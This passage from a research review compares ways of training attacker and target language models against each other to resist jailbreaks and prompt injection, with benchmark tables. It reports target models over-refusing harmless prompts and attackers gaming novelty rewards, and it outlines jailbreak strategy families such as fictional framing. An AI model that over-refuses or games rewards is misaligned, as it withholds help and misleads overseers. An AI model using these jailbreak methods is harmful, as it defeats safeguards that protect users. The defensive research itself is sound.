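| No further training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Adapting attacker, no prior attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Adapting attacker, fine-tuned on attacks first | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The second row shows why ranking schedules by ASR can mislead. That target saw no attacks in training, yet its ASR equals that of the target trained against a fixed attacker. It achieved this by refusing prompts that look like jailbreaks, including half of the harmless ones. It answered nearly all the plainer XSTest prompts, so it seems to have learned to treat elaborate wording as a sign of harm.

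Per thousand prompts of each kind, the full system in the last row lets through 71 more attacks than the system trained with a fixed attacker, but it answers 52 more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and 133 more of XSTest's. Its general answers are also much better. The researchers prefer the full system for its balance, which is reasonable for a general assistant. But the adapting attacker may only have moved the target to a different point on the same trade-off between blocking attacks and being helpful, and training with a fixed attacker and a larger reward for helpfulness might have reached that point too.

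There was no such trade-off in the two agent experiments. Like the target in *CoDeL*, the agent that Wang and colleagues trained did better on both measures with an adapting attacker. Without task weighting, it scored 36.7% on ALFWorld, a planning test, with the adapting attacker and 30.9% with the fixed one.

### How often to switch sides

Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the length of the phases and kept the rest of the system the same. They also tested co-training without first training the attacker and a simpler way of combining the rewards. Every variant ran for 300 steps with three seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations in per cent.

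| Variant | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, switching every 10 steps | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |
| No earlier training for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |
| Rewards added up before normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |

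Switching every ten steps gave slightly lower ASRs than switching every step, but the difference is within the spread between seeds. The largest gap is 5.3 points, on DAN. With three runs per schedule, its standard error is about 4.8 points, so the gap would have to reach roughly 13 points to pass a conventional significance test. This experiment could therefore fail to detect a smaller effect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the attacker's earlier training and the separate normalisation of rewards as especially important. The means are consistent with this, but none of the differences in the table would pass the same test. The clearest difference, the rise on HarmBench when the attacker starts without earlier training, is about twice its standard error. On WildJailbreak, removing either component roughly tripled the spread between seeds, so the components may do more to prevent occasional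 bad runs than to improve typical ones.

The experiment also tests only fast schedules. At either setting, the attacker's information about the target is never more than ten updates old, so the result provides little evidence about phases of hundreds of updates or an attacker that stays frozen throughout.

### Choices that mattered more

Paulus and colleagues changed several parts of their system one at a time, which lets us compare the cost of fixing the attacker with the cost of other changes:

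| System | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each text separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest weights write the text, no EMA copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Replacing the exponential moving average (EMA) copies with the latest weights worsened the WildJailbreak result by 41 points, about five times as much as keeping the attacker fixed did. Having the judge score texts one at a time, instead of comparing two, worsened it by 22 points. Both effects are much larger than the variation between seeds that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in their full system.

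The EMA copies are partly a scheduling choice, since they determine which version of the opponent each side faces. The paper doesn't make clear how far they lag behind the latest weights, but such a large effect would be hard to explain if they were almost current. Under the usual interpretation of the decay rate, they reflect weights that are on average 19 updates old, so the more robust target came from the schedule with older opponents.

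The lagging opponent may not have caused the improvement, because removing the copies also changed the text from which each model learned about its own behaviour and the weights that the researchers kept at the end. With GRPO, the latest weights work better. EMA copies raised the ASR on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6% and on DAN from 31.7% to 63.7%, and both of these higher rates are worse than with no training. Paulus and colleagues explain that DPO works well with text from an older model, while GRPO seems to require text from the current one.

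The attacker's ability also affects the target's robustness. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, the target's ASR fell from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench. The target also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, 88.8% instead of 95.6%. *MAGIC* reports a result in the opposite direction. Its attacker without prior attack training produced the target with the lower ASR, but that target also refused more.

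Task weights can matter as much as whether the attacker adapts. Wang and colleagues' full system gives more weight to tasks on which the target sometimes does well and sometimes badly, since the target can learn the most from them. When they applied these weights only to the attacker's updates, the ASR on Agent-SafetyBench dropped from 22.9% to 14.1%, slightly more than when they let the attacker adapt, but the ALFWorld score fell from 36.7% to 29.1%. Applying the weights to both models gave the best scores on the planning and tool-use tests, with an ASR of 17.8%.

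### Two accounts of GRPO

The two groups that looked most closely at co-training with GRPO disagree about whether it is stable. Paulus and colleagues saw both models' rewards fluctuate widely. The target's reward was lower than with DPO, and its performance on validation prompts declined over time. They recommend DPO or a closely related method, though they say better settings or rewards might help GRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that all their GRPO variants trained stably, including those that skipped prior attacker training or switched between attacker and target at every step.

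The disagreement is partly about what counts as stable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite as evidence of stability that the target stayed helpful on held-out harmless prompts in every run. But the attacker's and target's rewards fluctuated, and in a longer run they took around 500 steps to settle. Judged by how smooth the reward curves are, their training might not look so different.

The systems differ in other ways that could matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues reward several qualities separately and, in their full system, start with a trained attacker. They also train the target on unaltered harmless requests, whereas Paulus and colleagues have their attacker rewrite such requests to provoke refusals. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the GRPO version of Paulus and colleagues' system cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 1.5%, but the model then answered only 45.6% of the harmless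 prompts. With the DPO version, the attack success rate was 6.4% and the model answered 69.9% of the harmless prompts.

The judge may also explain much of GRPO's apparent disadvantage. In the main comparison by Paulus and colleagues, GRPO used separate scores and DPO used paired comparisons. When DPO also used separate scores, its average ASR over HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN was 21.9%, close to GRPO's 23.0%. Deriving GRPO's scores from paired comparisons made the model safer but less useful.

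### Tests with adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks usually succeed more often than ready-made ones, even against co-trained targets. The full *MAGIC* target had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.5% on HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks reached higher ASRs, 25.3% for PAIR and 54.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies as it runs. A different judge scored these attacks, so the increase may not be entirely due to adaptation. Training still helped, since the same two methods reached 44.4% and 75.0% against the original model.

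Wang and colleagues tested their models on 100 starting points for tasks that they had kept out of training. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the untrained target and 49.8% of the time against the final target, which had trained with it. Attacks on the final target succeeded less often on the public benchmarks, between 6% and 31% of the time.

The main results of these studies don't include an adaptive attack on the target trained against a fixed attacker, though adaptive attacks are where one would most expect training against an adapting attacker to help. *CoDeL* attributes its target's ability to generalise to continued pressure from the attacker. On two suites of adaptive prompt injections, the co-trained target had ASRs of 8.1% and 12.4%, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for the best competing defence. But that defence differs in many ways, and the comparison omits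 the target trained on fixed attacks, which was needed to test the claim.

The researchers also tested their target on 132 delayed attacks that the *CoDeL* search had found in the frozen-target run. The target hadn't trained on these attacks, but it had trained on others from the same search and the same language model, so the test favours it over defences that hadn't trained on attacks in this style.

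### Why scores from different papers cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to combine these results and rank the schedules across papers. Three of the studies even use the same target, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the same public tests. Yet they disagree about how robust that model is before any adversarial training:

| Test of the untrained model | Paulus and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues | *MAGIC* |
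|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench ASR | 31.6% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| WildJailbreak ASR | 69.6% | 85.9% | 70.1% |
| DAN ASR | 36.3% | 39.3% | 32.7% |
| XSTest harmless prompts answered | 82.4% | 95.6% | 94.0% |

The papers use different judges. Paulus and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge whether a reply is harmful, Bullwinkel and colleagues use the classifier each benchmark recommends, and *MAGIC* uses Qwen3Guard. The prompts may also differ. For HarmBench, Paulus and colleagues and *MAGIC* report results for ready-made jailbreaks and plain requests separately, while Bullwinkel and colleagues report a single number.

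These differences are large enough to mislead. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the scores for Paulus and colleagues' target into a table with their own baseline. The table lists the target's XSTest score as 81.2% and the untrained model's as 95.6%, which suggests that training lowered the score by 14 points. In the original measurements, the untrained model scored 82.4%, so the drop was about one point. On HarmBench, both groups report a target with an ASR of 4.7%, but one group started from 18.8% and the other from 31.6%.

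Measuring each target against its own baseline doesn't correct for differences between judges, because two judges can agree about a model before adversarial training and disagree about it afterward. On plain HarmBench requests, *MAGIC* reports an attack success rate for the original Qwen model of 25.0% with Qwen3Guard and 25.6% in a separate test with GPT-4o. For the co-trained target, the rates are 1.9% and 13.4%, and for a public Self-RedTeam model they are 4.7% and 19.4%. Both gaps exceed 11 points. By comparison, the target of Paulus and colleagues did 8.1 points worse on WildJailbreak when the attacker was frozen.

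## Experiments that measure how varied the attacks stay

A target can learn only from the failures in its training data, so an attacker with a high success rate can still produce poor training data if its attacks are too similar.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran two existing prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a frozen Qwen3-4B, then trained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks and supplied 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and supplied 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was more vulnerable. The most effective of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

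There were only 40 test tasks, so the gap is 19 failures against 11. The other three comparisons, which varied the model and the training method, differed by only one or two tasks, once in PISmith's favour. The results show that extra successful attacks don't necessarily help the target. He and colleagues think a lack of variety is the likely reason, but the results don't establish this.

### Attack diversity retention

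Tava's measure of variety, attack diversity retention (ADR), uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. With $d_b(u)$ for the average distance between pairs of attacks on held-out request $b$ after $u$ attacker updates,

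$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means attacks on the same request are as spread out as they were before training. In one run, the average distance between attacks fell from 0.228 to 0.137, an ADR of 0.60.

This scale is easy to misread because attacks on the same goal resemble each other even when their strategies differ. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the strategy while keeping the goal lowered cosine similarity by only 0.07 to 0.13. In its data, two attacks with the same strategy were still 71% to 81% as far apart as two with different strategies. If Tava's embedding model behaves similarly, an attacker could end up using only one strategy and still have an ADR above 0.7.

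### Three co-training runs

In Tava's first study, three co-training runs with different seeds ended at ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, after 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates. The narrowing wasn't steady, and in two runs ADR rose well above 1 before it fell. Over the same training, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt worked against the original target rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

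The kinds of attack also changed. An automatic labeller sorted the successful attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests to translate, summarise or otherwise reformat harmful content fell from 53% to 16%.

A falling ADR doesn't always mean fewer attack families. At the end of the third run, four families each supplied between 17% and 32% of the successes, yet ADR was about as low as in the first run, where one family supplied 79%. Tava's later analysis found that in one of the runs, the mix of families became more even while attacks of the same family on the same request became more similar.

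Part of the fall comes from the attacks growing 16% to 107% longer, because longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

### Freezing the target or slowing the attacker

All three of those runs updated the target, so they can't show whether co-training caused the narrowing. The second study compares co-training to freezing the target, and adds a co-training run with the attacker's learning rate halved. Success in the table is the share of attacks on held-out requests that worked against the original target.

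| | Co-training | Frozen target | Co-training, half attacker learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

After 12 updates, the attacker facing a frozen target had lost half its variety, while the attacker trained alongside its target had lost only about a tenth. After 24 updates, the two had nearly equal variety, so updating the target delayed the loss but didn't prevent it.

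The slower attacker kept the most variety, partly because it had learned less. Tava therefore also compared the runs at similar levels of success. When 50% to 60% of attacks worked, average ADR was 0.87 with co-training, 0.71 at half the learning rate and 0.64 with the frozen target. When at least 70% worked, it was 0.55 with co-training and 0.51 with the frozen target. The comparison at 50% to 60% uses one to four checkpoints per run.

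Each method was run only once, and chance matters a lot early in training. The co-training and frozen-target runs had identical settings until the first target update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 just before it. The first study's runs allow a rough check because they used the same co-training method. Their ADRs after 12 updates were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, all well above the frozen-target run's 0.496, so freezing the target probably made the attacks lose variety faster. But their ADRs first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, about when the frozen-target run's did. The six-update delay in the table may therefore be due in large part to one unusually varied co-training run.

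The results also depend on a single embedding model. A second measure of variety, which is higher when two attacks share fewer three-word sequences, stayed near its maximum throughout because attacks on the same request rarely share exact phrases. This neither confirms nor contradicts the fall in ADR, since attacks can use the same trick in different words.

### The success-only reward

Tava's proposed cause is the attacker's reward, which is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for any other. A tenth version of a working trick earns as much as a new trick. The narrowing could then proceed as follows:

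1. Some kinds of attack work better than others. In the first half of training, an attack succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often if the most similar attack in the previous batch had succeeded.
2. Successful attacks resemble one another. From the first update, the average distance between them was only 70% to 93% of the distance between all attacks on the same requests.
3. GRPO makes the successful attacks more probable, so the next batch covers a narrower range.

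The first two patterns also appeared with the frozen target, so neither requires the target to adapt. Tava found little sign that the random selection of attacks for training caused the narrowing. Unusually large updates can't be the main cause, because the attacker with the halved learning rate made only small updates and its attacks still narrowed.

Under a KL penalty, a small advantage in success rate could let one kind of attack dominate. If one attack succeeds 5 percentage points more often than another, the formula for the best attacker multiplies its relative odds by $e^{0.05/\beta}$. This factor is about 1.6 at $\beta=0.1$, but about 22,000 at Tava's $\beta=0.005$. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 points more often than the rest, so a long enough run could produce almost only attacks with that opening.

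Studies of reinforcement learning in general have found a similar loss of variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the variety of a model's output keeps declining without a KL penalty. The penalty preserves some of that variety but lowers training accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models often settle on a few outputs even when many others earn the same or nearly the same reward.

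Tava never changed the reward, so the reward's role remains a hypothesis. The study also did not measure whether an update made earlier successes more probable. In the first three runs, a family's overrepresentation among the successes barely correlated with its growth in the next batch (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). In the later runs, the correlations were 0.30 to 0.65. It is also unclear why some attacks have an advantage. The target may be weak against them, or the judge may count them as successes too easily.

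### Active Attacks: repeatedly closing off what works

Yun and colleagues use updates to the target deliberately, to push the attacker toward new failures. Their attacker receives no particular goal and may write any short prompt that draws a harmful reply. Their method, Active Attacks, works as follows:

1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps against a frozen target and store the prompts that draw harmful replies.
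2. Fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts stored so far.
3. Return the attacker to its starting weights, clear its memory of earlier prompts and repeat, for 5,000 attacker steps in total.
4. Train a final attacker on the prompts from all the rounds, and use its prompts to fine-tune the final target.

Active Attacks and its main baseline both use a GFlowNet, a method designed to sample many high-reward prompts instead of searching for the single best one, but the baseline trains the attacker against a target that never changes. The baseline's prompts still clustered in one category of harm, while those from Active Attacks covered six of the safety classifier's eleven categories. Yun and colleagues also measured variety by category because they found that embedding distance could be high even when nearly all the prompts belonged to one category.

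To test whether the extra variety helped the target, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of it, each on 1,024 prompts from a different method, and attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. The baseline's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained with Active Attacks, while Active Attacks' prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained with the baseline. These figures come from opposite directions of one test, although the paper's abstract presents them as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%. The ratio between them exceeds 400 mainly because the smaller figure is almost zero.

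The 31.28% is also an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Still, the imbalance appeared again with three other target models, where Active Attacks succeeded 24% to 31% of the time and the baseline less than 1%.

The intermediate fine-tuning added 1 hour 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training, or roughly 6%. It takes little time because the target learns from stored prompts, without generating and scoring new exchanges.

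Unlike the baseline, Active Attacks updates the target, restarts the attacker and pools prompts from several rounds. An experiment that kept the restarts and pooling but froze the target would show how much the target's updates contribute.

### Why the two results can both be right

Active Attacks trains its target much more than Tava does. Each round fine-tunes the target for 200 steps with 1,024 examples per batch, while Tava's target gets about 12 steps on at most 96 pairs. Late in Tava's co-training, 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attacks still worked against the updated target. Attacks similar to earlier successes also kept their advantage after the target's updates. Because these attacks still earned reward, the attacker was under little pressure to find different ones. Tava notes that more extensive target training could give a different result.

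Yun and colleagues also restart their attacker each round, whereas Tava's keeps any habit it has formed.

The measures of variety also differ. ADR compares attacks on the same request by one attacker at one point in training, while Yun and colleagues count topics across prompts gathered from several rounds. Their collection could be varied even if each round's attacker produced a narrow range of prompts. The variety of the whole collection is what matters for the target, provided the target doesn't forget the earlier prompts. Similarly, Tava's targets received many reformatting attacks early and many hypothetical ones later, a change that ADR measured at a single update can't capture.

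Training on attacks that cover many topics can still leave a target vulnerable to other styles of attack. For example, a target trained on plain questions about six kinds of harm may still fail when someone asks the same questions through role-play.

Together, the results suggest that updating the target keeps attacks varied to the extent that it stops the attacker's most frequent attacks from working. Liu and colleagues also report that training both sides of Self-RedTeam produced diverse attacks. A direct test would repeat Tava's co-training run with much stronger target updates, both with and without restarting the attacker.

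### Varying the words

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attackers' attacks became less varied, and tried to prevent this by controlling token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They tested two methods while training attackers against a frozen GPT-4.1. The first adds a bonus for keeping entropy high in the first five tokens, where an attack's strategy usually takes shape. The second, OPEFO, adjusts each token's weight in the update so that overall entropy stays roughly constant.

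| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made attacks slightly more varied but about 10 points less successful, and raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the text incoherent. OPEFO changed little. In the samples the researchers read, nearly every attack was set in a thriller or crime novel, both without a remedy and with OPEFO. The bonus added documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but all still hid the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

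Token entropy can't distinguish a change of strategy from a change of wording. Choosing at random between "thriller" and "crime novel" raises entropy as much as choosing between a novel and a cipher. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their co-trained target is weak against DAN's role-play jailbreaks because the attacks it trained on were narrow. The entropy experiments used a frozen target, so they don't show whether either remedy would help in co-training.

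### Rewarding new strategies

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker probably needs a reward for new strategies, but new strategies are hard to recognise. When RL-Hammer's developers rewarded differences in wording or embeddings, their attacker earned the reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

He and colleagues try to measure the strategy itself:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the target from its task, leaving out details such as email addresses.
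2. A statistical method reduces the descriptions to a dictionary of recurring strategies, for example pretending that the user's task is already finished.
3. For each new attack, a grader gives a score $E$ between 0 and 1 for how fully the dictionary explains it.
4. A successful attack earns an extra reward based on $1-E$, and a failed attack earns no extra reward.
5. At intervals, the system adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones.

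Without the condition in step 4, the attacker could earn the novelty reward with gibberish. Keeping the old strategies in step 5 stops it from earning that reward repeatedly by alternating between two tricks.

To check coverage, the researchers measured how well the strategies each attacker found explained attacks from ChatInject, a separate method. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score also stopped improving early. With the new reward, the scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The target was frozen throughout, so a developer can broaden an attacker's strategies without updating it. The higher scores support Tava's suspicion about the reward, although the coverage test uses the same kind of score that the new attacker trained on.

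Adaptive attacks on the fully trained targets succeeded at most 10% of the time on AgentDojo. But He et al. also changed how the target learns, so this result can't be attributed to greater attack variety alone.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest other options that don't change the attacker's reward. A developer could give the attacker several different sets of instructions, or train it against several targets, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. A developer could also add jailbreaks from outside sources to the target's training, which would expose the target to other strategies even if the attacker kept using a narrow range of them.

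## One shared model, or two adapters on a frozen base

When the attacker and the target are separate models, a developer can freeze one while the other learns. Some systems instead use a single set of weights for both roles, so any update that changes how the model answers prompts also changes how it writes attacks. The developer could save an old copy as a fixed opponent, but the model in training would still change in both roles.

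### How Self-RedTeam works

Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, repeats these steps:

1. Give the model a plain request and the attacker's instructions. It rewrites a harmful request to make the harm less obvious, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious.
2. Give the same model the rewritten prompt and the target's instructions. It writes a reply.
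3. Have a judge model, WildGuard, label whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Update the shared weights on the text from both roles.

In each role, the model reasons before it writes its answer. Neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it.

The target gains reward for a harmless reply and loses reward for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses reward for the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of these two rewards. Smaller terms reward both roles for using the right format and reward the attacker for not changing whether a request is harmful.

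Liu and colleagues normalise the rewards separately for each role and found this particularly important. If they pooled the rewards while the target was winning most exchanges, almost every attack would count as worse than average and almost every reply as better.

The 26,000 training requests come from WildJailbreak, and half are harmful. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, and the target sees the rest unaltered. The full system also trains on 30,000 ordinary examples, with answers from the original model, to protect general ability.

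### Results on five models

The researchers trained four standard models and a version of Llama with its safety training removed. Each cell shows the results before and after training. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of answers to general requests.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 51.7% → 33.0% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
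| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.7% → 10.6% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 54.0% → 23.9% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 93.7% → 39.6% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

Every model became much harder to attack. The Qwen models lost little helpfulness, while the Llama models lost more.

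Adaptive attacks still worked fairly often after Self-RedTeam training. Against Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's attack success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several messages, and its rate fell only from 88% to 80%, possibly because Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges.

### Training only one role

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B in the target's role alone. "Ordinary examples" in the table means the extra training that protects general ability.

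| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Target's role only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Target's role only, with ordinary examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
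| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

Self-play produced a much lower ASR on WildJailbreak. On DAN, its advantage disappeared once both runs included ordinary examples.

This comparison is weaker evidence about schedules than it seems. The target-only runs used a fixed set of requests, apparently without any rewriting, so self-play added both disguised attacks and an attacker that adapts. In the experiments by Paulus and colleagues, an attacker that kept rewriting requests but never learned produced most of the improvement. Self-RedTeam's comparison doesn't include a run with that kind of attacker.

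Hidden reasoning had mixed effects. When training included no ordinary examples, both runs with hidden reasoning scored about 15 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than the original model, while self-play without hidden reasoning did not lower the score. But Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts when trained without hidden reasoning, compared with 93.6% with the full system.

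Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the target's role alone, and no more GPU memory.

The researchers also trained only the attacker's role, against a fixed target. GPT-4o sorted the resulting attacks into 35 known tactics, and one tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns, even when the original requests were unrelated. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 4.6 under self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone.

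This agrees with Tava's finding that attacks lose variety faster against a frozen target. However, the self-play model was also learning to answer prompts, so the moving target wasn't the only difference. The attacker trained alone had also found a shortcut: only about 60% of its rewrites preserved whether the original request was harmful or harmless.

Liu and colleagues also measured the attacks' perplexity under the original model, which is higher for less predictable text. It was 8.6 for attacks from the attacker trained alone and 24.7 for those from self-play. They interpret the higher figure as a sign of new strategies. It is also what we would expect if a moving target pushes attacks away from ordinary text, which is the argument for freezing the target. Either new ideas or odd wording can raise perplexity, so both explanations may be partly right.

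### Safety Self-Play and its store of failures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also use one model for both roles. In their system, Safety Self-Play, a judge scores each reply from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score}-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-\text{score}}{4}$$

and always add up to 1. The training objective is the sum $\lambda r_{\text{att}} + r_{\text{def}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attacker's role. At $\lambda = 1$ this sum is the same whatever the model does. The model can therefore learn only if each reward applies just to the text that its own role wrote.

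The system keeps two pools of failures, one of goals for which the attacker found no good attack and one of attacks that the target failed to resist. It chooses which failure $i$ to replay by the highest value of

$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on that item, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is a constant. The first term raises the score of bad failures, and the second raises the score of those rarely replayed. With $N=100$ and $c=0.5$, an attack that still earns the target nothing after nine replays scores 1.34. An attack that earned it 0.25 and has never been replayed scores 1.82, so the system replays that one first.

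After each replay, the system updates the item's reward and removes the item from the pool if the reward is high enough. This concentrates training on unsolved problems but weakens the protection against forgetting. If the target later becomes vulnerable to a removed attack again, that attack returns to the pool only if the attacker rediscovers it.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Safety Self-Play reduced PAIR's ASR from 80.4% to 2.4% and DAN's from 92.4% to 1.3%. A target trained with *MART* had ASRs of 12.1% for PAIR and 8.5% for DAN. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of replay. All 5,000 training goals are harmful, and the objective doesn't penalise refusing harmless requests, so low ASRs alone don't show that the target can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The tests also differ from those of Liu and colleagues, who measured a PAIR ASR of only 30.5%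 on the same model before training.

### The case against sharing weights

If the attacker and target share weights, training the target to refuse harmful requests might also make the attacker refuse to write attacks. *MAGIC* found that Llama-3.1-8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests even before any adversarial training, and therefore fine-tuned a separate attacker first.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, make a more general objection. Let $r$ be the target's reward for reply $y$ to attack $x$, and $-r$ the attacker's. The shared weights then move in the direction

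$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

If the target resists an attack, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict, and that the model settles into "self-consistency", where it writes attacks it can already handle.

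Part of this would happen with two separate models as well, since any attacker learns to avoid attacks that fail. The problem specific to sharing is that one role's update can damage the other role's skill. Write $g_A$ and $g_D$ for the attacker's and target's gradients. A small step $\eta g_D$ for the target changes the attacker's expected reward, through the attacks it writes, by about

$$\eta\, g_A \cdot g_D$$

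If this product is negative, improving the target makes the model worse at attacking. If it is near zero, the roles hardly affect each other. The argument doesn't determine which is the case, so the product has to be measured.

Sharing requires only one trainable model, and the two roles start with the same knowledge and ability, though two adapters on the same base also start out equal. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the target dominate when two untrained sides learned separately, so an even match can't be taken for granted. But an even match may not be ideal, because they got a lower attack success rate by training the target against a larger attacker, which a shared model can't provide.

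### Two adapters on frozen weights

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the pretrained weights and gives each role its own LoRA adapter. For a frozen weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W + B_A A_A \;\text{ as the attacker}, \qquad W + B_D A_D \;\text{ as the target}$$

Training changes only the narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter, in which the narrow side of each matrix is 16 wide, holds about 131,000. Each $B$ normally starts at zero, so both roles begin identical to the original model.

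The adapters added 50 to 250 million parameters, about 1% to 3% of each model. The largest run took five hours on three GPUs. The table compares the results with Self-RedTeam, which trains all the weights. The last column shows the average over five tests of reasoning and mathematics.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | HarmBench ASR | XSTest harmless prompts answered | Reasoning |
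|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 94.9% | 67.7% | 24.1% | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| 3B, Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 60.3% | 15.6% | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| 3B, two adapters | 72.1% | 32.0% | 8.8% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
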